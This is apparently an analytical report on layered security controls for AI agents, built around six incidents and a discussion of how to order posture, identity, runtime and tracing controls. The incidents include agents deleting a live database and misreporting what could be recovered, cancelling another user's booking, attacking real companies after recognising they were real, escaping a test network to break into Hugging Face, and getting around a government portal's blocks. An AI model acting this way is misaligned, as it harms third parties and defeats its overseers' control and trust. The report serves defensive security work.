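Keeping test and live data in separate databases would have prevented the loss at the configuration stage, because the same command would have destroyed only test data. A posture review could have revealed beforehand that a coding agent could write to the live database. At a later stage, a credential without permission to delete live data would also have prevented the loss, as would a runtime rule that blocked destructive commands during a freeze.

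Tracing could only have explained this loss, because a single command caused it. The backup kept the harm small. An independent log would still have helped Lemkin with the repair, because the agent's account of what was recoverable was false.

### The gym class: noticed within minutes, but too late

The gym case had the fastest detection of the six. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies the user as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm. He was trying out OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as an agent on a user's behalf. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*. The events went as follows:

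1. Bird asked the agent to book classes that tended to fill up quickly. It found that the booking software barely checked what a member was allowed to do, and it booked him in well beyond the normal window.
2. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up.
3. The agent tested whether it could cancel someone else's place, and removed the person at the top of the list.
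4. It told Bird what it had done. He asked it to put the person back, and it couldn't.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the message in which the agent told Bird that the system had "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. A tracing product could hardly have raised the alarm sooner or more clearly, but the warning didn't help the person who lost the place, because the agent could cancel a reservation but not restore it.

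The booking company had the earliest opportunity to prevent this. A tester with two accounts could have found the flaw before any agent did by logging in as one member and trying to cancel the other's place. Once the flaw was live, the service needed to check that the member making the request owned the reservation, as the account service does in the support example. This check works against people as well as agents, whatever agent software a member uses.

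Bird could also have required approval for such actions. In its notice on the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human review of agents' actions, particularly those that affect other users or outside services. Bird wanted the removal undone as soon as he heard of it, so he would probably have refused a prompt that read "remove another member from the waiting list".

The evidence for this case is thin. Anthropic declined to comment and the gym software company wouldn't discuss specifics, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Accounts also differ on how far ahead the agent booked in the first breach. Schneier's extract says several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says months beyond the limit.

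### Salesloft Drift: an agent's access without the agent

Drift is a website chatbot that many companies connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that thieves had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and access keys. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft, which owned Drift, and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its code repositories between March and June, and had then reached the cloud environment from which they took the tokens.

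The thieves presented the chatbot's tokens directly to Salesforce, so their requests would not have passed through a gateway that checked the chatbot's tool calls. Runtime enforcement could have helped only at Salesforce, where a cap on bulk exports would have reduced how much data the thieves could take with each token.

Access policy could have prevented the theft of customer data, as it did at Okta. Okta reported that the thieves tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is the most direct comparison among the six cases, since the same thieves succeeded at other companies with the same kind of token. Tying each token to a key might also have worked, but the thieves had broken into the environment where Drift kept its tokens and might have taken the keys too.

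Posture work could have limited the damage. Companies that no longer used Drift could have removed the connection, and the others could have narrowed what it could read. They could also have looked for passwords that staff and customers had typed into support cases, which were the thieves' main target.

Twelve days passed between the first known export and the revocation. A customer that noticed a strange export on the first day could have cancelled its own token and protected whatever the thieves hadn't yet copied. That would not have helped a small company whose records were all in the first export.

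### Anthropic: a simulation connected to the internet

Anthropic's model was misinformed about its limits, whereas Replit's agent disregarded a limit that was stated but not enforced. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

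Anthropic found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, apparently believing the registry was part of the exercise. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the registry's own security software removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
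- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. By the next day, Anthropic had identified all three incidents from evidence that had been in the transcripts for up to three months. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

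A posture check could have prevented all three incidents. Before the first run, someone could have tried to reach an outside address from each test machine, and any reply would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented them. At runtime, a firewall that blocked outside connections by default would also have prevented the incidents, whether or not the model correctly identified its environment.

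Stronger logins at the affected companies could have limited the harm, because the models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login. But a model that scans 9,000 targets will probably find another weak one if the first is secure.

Live monitoring could also have limited the harm, by stopping runs partway or by exposing the misconfiguration in April, before the later incidents. But only six runs were involved, one in every 23,501, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with them. For tests that are supposed to be offline, a much simpler rule that flags any successful connection to an outside address would do better, because such a connection is already a sign that something is wrong.

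Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but gives no test results. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated, reports that the company paused AI training and tightened its security procedures afterwards.

### Hugging Face: warnings before the harm

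Unlike Anthropic's models, which used access that was already open, OpenAI's agents broke through access restrictions. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes cybersecurity tests of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service.

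The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Looking for answers to their test tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using credentials that its users had accidentally made public. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings:

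| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | On-call staff linked it to the test but advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed a credential that the agents had shared |
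| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no response that day |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI hadn't yet noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face and began containment |

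If the harm is the break-in at Hugging Face, tracing could have prevented it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. It couldn't undo the actions it reported, but those actions had not yet hurt Hugging Face. If staff had stopped the tests then, or kept them stopped after 5 July, these agents would not have been running on 11 July. The failure was in the decision that followed the alert. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate at the time that the agents had been exchanging messages through the package service, or why that mattered.

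OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which also covers the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Posture assessment could have prevented the harm even earlier, because the configuration already showed a path from the test machines to the package service and from there to the internet. A scanner for known flaws would have missed flaws that nobody knew about, but OpenAI could have cut the path without knowing how an agent might exploit the service, by loading the necessary packages beforehand. It removed the service from this environment after the breach. The tests also needed a review. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and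 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI tried a narrower fix by removing the shared credential and blocking the known routes, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started. Better control of credentials could still have limited the later damage. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset, and the attack would have been harder if Hugging Face or the credentials' owners had revoked them.

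It's unclear whether runtime enforcement would have been enough. A network control blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package service. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, its model-based check, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But these tests were preliminary replays, and if Auto-review had missed even one action, agents that shared their discoveries might still have caused the harm.

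The independent analysis that OpenAI commissioned from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the only source for the May and June warnings, which matter most for judging whether tracing could have worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the same company report.

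### The Medicare portal: 83 days to a notification

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament in late November. The internal agent was tasked with researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

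The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

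In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with the institute and two other bodies as entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But it now appears from the documents that the agent sought non-public data at the institute too, although it didn't get any.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

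The government's systems missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Posture work at Services Australia could have prevented the access. The portal was an old system open to the public, and testing might have found the flaw. Retiring the portal would have removed the flaw even if nobody had found it. The minister responsible has since asked for the data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform.

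It is unclear whether a stricter access policy would have prevented the harm. OpenAI said in its email that the agent needed no private account or password, so rules about what each account may do would not have applied to it. Requiring a login might have kept the agent away from the vulnerable part of the portal, but published reports contain too little detail about the flaw to settle this.

Runtime enforcement is equally hard to judge. Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. OpenAI could have limited the agent to reading ordinary web pages, but the agent's requests went through the portal's public interface. Neither side has released the details needed to tell whether a rule could have distinguished those requests from legitimate queries.

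Tracing would probably have come too late to protect the files. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern and may then take another 30 minutes to investigate before pausing the agent. If the intrusion lasted about an hour, as the timeline suggests, the pause could have come as the intrusion ended. A faster report would still have been valuable because the flaw stayed open for almost three months, and anyone else could have found it.

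### What six cases can't measure

Posture assessment looks effective in these cases partly because of hindsight. Once investigators know the route an attack took, they can almost always name a configuration change that would have closed it. Before the attack, that change was one of many possible fixes, and even if someone had made it, the agent might have found another route.

Counting incidents can't show how often a layer works either. Incident records usually leave out the attacks that a control blocks, and they don't show how many agents rely on each control. Suppose 10,000 agents use a control that fails against 1% of attacks, and 100 agents use one that fails against half. If every agent faces one attack, the better control is involved in 100 incidents and the worse one in 50.

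These six cases aren't a representative sample of agents, and they aren't independent of each other. The Anthropic, Hugging Face and Medicare incidents all happened in AI companies' internal tests with safeguards missing or reduced, so they are a poor guide to agents at an ordinary support desk. Anthropic and OpenAI found two of these incidents by searching old records after the Hugging Face breach became public. Other companies may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

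The marks below are therefore judgements about individual cases. "Could prevent" means a realistic control in that layer could have stopped the main harm, if people had acted on any warning it gave.

| Case | Posture assessment | Identity and access policy | Runtime enforcement | Tracing | Earliest control that could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could prevent | Could prevent | Could prevent | Could only explain | Separate development and live databases |
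| Gym booking | Could prevent | Could prevent | Could prevent | Could only explain | A test of cancellations with two accounts |
| Salesloft Drift | Could limit | Could prevent | Could limit | Could limit | Connections only from approved addresses |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Could prevent | Could limit | Could prevent | Could limit | A check that test machines were offline |
| Hugging Face | Could prevent | Could limit | Unknown | Could prevent | No path from test machines to the internet through the package service |
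| Medicare portal | Could prevent | Unknown | Unknown | Could only explain | Repair or retirement of the old portal |

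## How do the layers depend on one another, and which should be built first?

The verdicts on the six incidents treat each layer as if a company could install it alone. In practice, most controls need information that another layer collects:

| Layer | What it needs | Which layer supplies it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture assessment | A record of the permissions and connections that agents use | Tracing | Unused permissions look necessary |
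| Identity and access policy | Each agent's owner and purpose | Posture assessment | Nobody can judge how much access is enough |
| Runtime enforcement | A list of agents and their routes to tools | Posture assessment | Unlisted agents avoid the check |
| Runtime enforcement | The agent and user behind each call | Identity and access policy | A user borrows someone else's authority |
| Tracing | The same identities | Identity and access policy | Staff can't establish which agent acted, or for whom |

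Runtime enforcement has the most obvious dependency, because a company can't guarantee that every request is checked unless it knows every route its agents use. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, proves that no request can bypass its checks, but the proof assumes that commands can reach the robot only through the checking program. SANS, a security training organisation, cites a survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Obsidian Security's *AI Runtime Security* (2026) mentions one company that found 377 Microsoft Copilot agents its security team hadn't known about.

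Obsidian also shows why rules need reliable identities. In the "maker mode" of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent runs on its creator's credentials no matter who uses it. If a Salesforce administrator builds the agent, a colleague with no Salesforce access can ask it for customer records. A rule that receives only the administrator's identity will allow the request, and the log will contain the administrator's name instead of the colleague's.

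Even the right identity isn't always enough to authorize a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the check should consider both who passed authority to the agent and where the text that prompted the call came from. A refund request can carry a valid token and still originate in a stranger's ticket, so the check needs tracing data while the agent is still working.

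Posture tools need traces because a list of permissions doesn't show which ones an agent uses. Traces can also reveal agents that are missing from the inventory. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, describes finding a coding agent that ran with every permission check bypassed. The agent was in no inventory and appeared only in activity data from a Windows machine.

A new agent has no history to examine. *PRISM* (2026) addresses this by treating the agent and its surroundings as a sandbox that can be reset repeatedly to test whether a type of task needs a particular tool. Analysis before deployment can also show where runtime checks should go. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents combine and identifies the configurations that need a runtime check, an approval step or less access.

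These dependencies form a circle. Access policy depends on posture data, posture assessment depends on traces, and traces depend on identities. A company therefore can't finish one layer before starting the next. It has to begin with rough versions and use each to improve the others.

### One cycle for the support agent

Suppose the support agent has two email permissions. One lets it reply to the ticket's owner. The other lets it email any address. It is left over from a trial in which the agent contacted couriers.

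1. Traces of 6,000 tickets contain thousands of replies but no message that used the wider permission.
2. A posture review compares the traces with the configuration and reports the wider permission as unused. The company removes it, so a malicious ticket can no longer make the agent email an outside address.
3. An attacker could still open a ticket and ask for another customer's details in the reply. The company adds a runtime rule that blocks a reply if the agent has opened anyone else's account during the run.
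4. New traces record each block. If many of them involve customers with two accounts, staff can let the rule accept both accounts after checking that they belong to the same person.

The traces can't prove that nobody will ever need the wider permission. If a share p of tickets needs it, the chance of seeing no use in 6,000 independent tickets is

$$(1-p)^{6000}$$

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 2,000, so the company can be fairly confident that the true share is below that, as long as future tickets resemble past ones. But a product recall might suddenly require the agent to write to suppliers, so staff should have a quick way to restore the permission. They should also check the uses that do appear in traces, because an attacker may have made some of them.

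Software can automate part of this cycle. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which limits tool calls according to behaviour learned from earlier runs, the user's intent and the source of each argument. If those runs include an unnoticed attack, Agent-Sentry could treat the attack as normal.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the broadest official advice on combining these controls. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The two agencies wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They divide the risks into five groups:

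| Risk group | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only the requesting user's |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on cached permission decisions |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structural | One agent invents a result, and other agents accept it as true |
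| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which one caused it |

The recommended controls come from all four layers. A central policy decision point should authorise each request. Monitoring should cover agents' internal reasoning, memory and tool calls as well as their outputs. Several independent monitors should compare agents' reports with system logs. The agencies want high-risk agents kept in separate domains without write access to logs, and they want a human to approve any high-impact action before it happens. Organisations should start agents with little access and autonomy, then expand or reduce both based on the agents' performance.

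The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the support agent, which handles money and customer records. But the same document explains how to approve high-impact actions, so the agencies apparently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

The guidance reports no tests of its recommendations and doesn't rank them. Its appendix lists prerequisites for any organisation that plans to introduce agents, including strong authentication, minimal access, short-lived credentials and tested incident response plans. Much of the list concerns identity, but it doesn't give a full order for building the layers.

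### Visibility first

Akamai, which sells a read-only scanner, suggests starting with a read-only inventory, "with nothing that can break production". A scanner that only reads can't reject an honest customer's refund, so a company can learn what it has before it writes rules that might.

NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) supports this order, placing inventories of users, devices, applications and data before its later phases. However, it covers computer systems in general, not agents specifically, and it cautions that it isn't a step-by-step sequence and that organisations can carry out activities concurrently. The AI security workbook from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) also lists asset visibility and governance first among three areas. CIS wrote its earlier AI guides with two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence.

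The main objection is that an inventory doesn't stop anything. An article in The Hacker News that promotes Token Security uses the term "visibility trap" for staff feeling in control because they have a list. Token Security has an interest in selling the next step, but the objection is sound, because if discovery takes 90 days, the support agent could leak the whole customer table on day 20.

### Identity first

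Token Security argues for access control by comparing it to fire safety. Sprinklers are useful, but building rules first limit how much fuel a room may hold, because something will eventually catch fire. Likewise, a company should assume that some prompt injection will succeed and limit what the agent can reach. Access limits work even if nobody predicted the attack, which is a considerable advantage over rules that have to recognise it.

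NHIMG's *Agentic security platforms split between runtime detection and access control* treats authorisation as the first control and runtime monitoring as a backstop. NHIMG sells training in identity management. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* (2026) also argues for putting identity first, citing *Runtime Security for AI Agents*, a report by Software Analyst Cyber Research and Stanford's business school. Okta sells identity software, and the cited report praises Okta's product.

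Booth and colleagues propose a NIST project that makes identity the basis for authorisation, delegation and logging. NIST has no product to sell, but the project was about identity from the start, so it doesn't compare this approach with the alternatives.

The main weakness, which Okta concedes, is that an agent can cause significant damage while staying within its permissions. The false claim about a missing parcel is one example, because the permission the agent needs to pay honest claims also lets it pay false ones.

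### Enforcement first

Obsidian argues that an agent's choices vary from run to run, so only a fixed rule applied when the agent acts can reliably stop a harmful action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) independently reaches a similar position and proposes a policy function that uses the agent's identity and earlier steps to estimate, before each action, how likely it is to break a rule. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework set out what organisations should control, but not how to enforce it at each action. The joint guidance also supports this position, as it calls for a decision on every request.

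But even these advocates build other layers before enforcement. Obsidian, which sells all the layers it recommends, starts with identity and inventory, then records what agents do, and adds blocking rules last. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes registering agents before checking their steps. "Runtime-first" therefore describes where control should act, not what a company should install first. Okta separately recommends investing in observability before adding rules that change with an agent's behaviour.

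Someone also has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that existing enforcement systems don't solve this problem. They also work poorly for agents that operate a browser or phone, where the tool call may be only a click at some position on the screen. A rule can't easily distinguish a click on "Save" from a click on "Delete" by its coordinates.

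Obsidian puts blocking rules last because, with an incomplete inventory, they stop known agents while unknown ones operate freely. That is true of rules attached to individual agents, but a rule inside a refund service also covers agents that nobody has listed. Most companies can name the systems that hold their money and customer records long before they can name every agent, so they can protect those systems while they are still finding agents.

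The NSA guideline supports this approach, advising organisations to protect critical data and services first and then secure the paths to them. The joint guidance also recommends refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in a trusted registry. An unlisted agent would then stop working until its owner registered it, so enforcement would help complete the inventory. The company should record requests from unlisted agents and keys for a few weeks before it starts refusing them, or it may cut off a payroll agent that nobody had listed.

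### Delay, maintenance and outages

Automatic checks usually add little delay. If a task has 30 tool calls and each check takes a tenth of a second, the customer waits three seconds longer. A human approval might take ten minutes, so a company should require it only for actions where a mistake would be worse than the wait.

Outages can matter more. Suppose the refund service works 99.9% of the time, which means almost nine hours of downtime a year. If every refund also needs a gateway, a policy decision point and an authorization server, each equally reliable and failing independently, refunds work only

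$$0.999^4 \approx 99.6\%$$

of the time, or about 35 hours of downtime a year. Letting refunds through during a failure would avoid the interruption, but it would also remove the protection. Akamai presents read-only operation as the safer start for production systems, but gives no figures for how often inline blocking causes outages.

Rules also need maintenance when tools change. If the refund tool switches from dollars to cents, a limit of 200 will block every refund over $2. If it switches from cents to dollars, a limit of 20,000, which used to mean $200, will allow a refund of $20,000. The team that changes the tool should have to test the rule before release. Rules inside a few important services are easier to maintain than separate copies for every agent, because each change needs only one update.

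### Controls for three actions

A company can choose controls for each action by how easily it can reverse the action, how fast harm can grow and where a check would cover every route:

| | Reading a public page | Issuing a $20 refund | Deleting production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company reverse it? | There is nothing to reverse, unless the request carried private data out | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Only with a backup that the agent can't delete |
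| How fast can harm grow? | It depends on what the agent does next | $72,000 an hour, at one refund a second | One command can cause the whole loss |
| Where does a check cover the most routes? | At the network exit, but not for tools on the model provider's servers | Inside the refund service | In the database's own permissions |
| Main control | Tracing, with limits on later actions | Narrow authority and fixed payment limits | No permission to delete, with human approval for exceptions |

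Asking a person to approve every public page would waste their attention. The agent can read pages freely while it has no private data, and the company can keep a trace of what it read. A page may contain injected instructions, so its text shouldn't determine who receives an email or a refund. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes a similar distinction: a search tool may accept untrusted web content, while an email tool may need arguments from the user, a verified result or an explicit approval. Once the agent has read customer records, the company should limit it to approved web addresses, because a request to an attacker's site could carry the data out. This limit wouldn't apply to a web search run on the model provider's servers, so the company may have to switch that tool off.

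A $20 refund is small, but an agent can issue many. The refund service should check the order and the customer's daily limit, then apply a limit across all customers. A company-wide limit of $2,000 a day would cap what an attacker with hundreds of accounts could take before staff reviewed the traces the next morning. The delay and staff time needed for human approval of each refund would usually outweigh the savings.

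Deleting production data needs the strictest controls because a trace would record the deletion only after the data was lost. The support agent has no reason to delete customer records, so its database credential shouldn't allow deletion. That limit also applies to a script or an unlisted agent that uses the same credential. If an agent does need to delete data, a person should first approve the deletion, and the approval should name the exact records. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* requires human involvement in high-impact actions, and the Australian Government's technical standard for AI lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions as a form of oversight.

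The company can also make the deletion reversible. The database could hide the records at once but keep them for seven days, under an account that the agent can't use. Tracing then becomes much more useful, because staff who notice a mistake on the third day can still restore the records. The delay wouldn't suit data that the company must erase immediately, so those deletions would still need approval beforehand.
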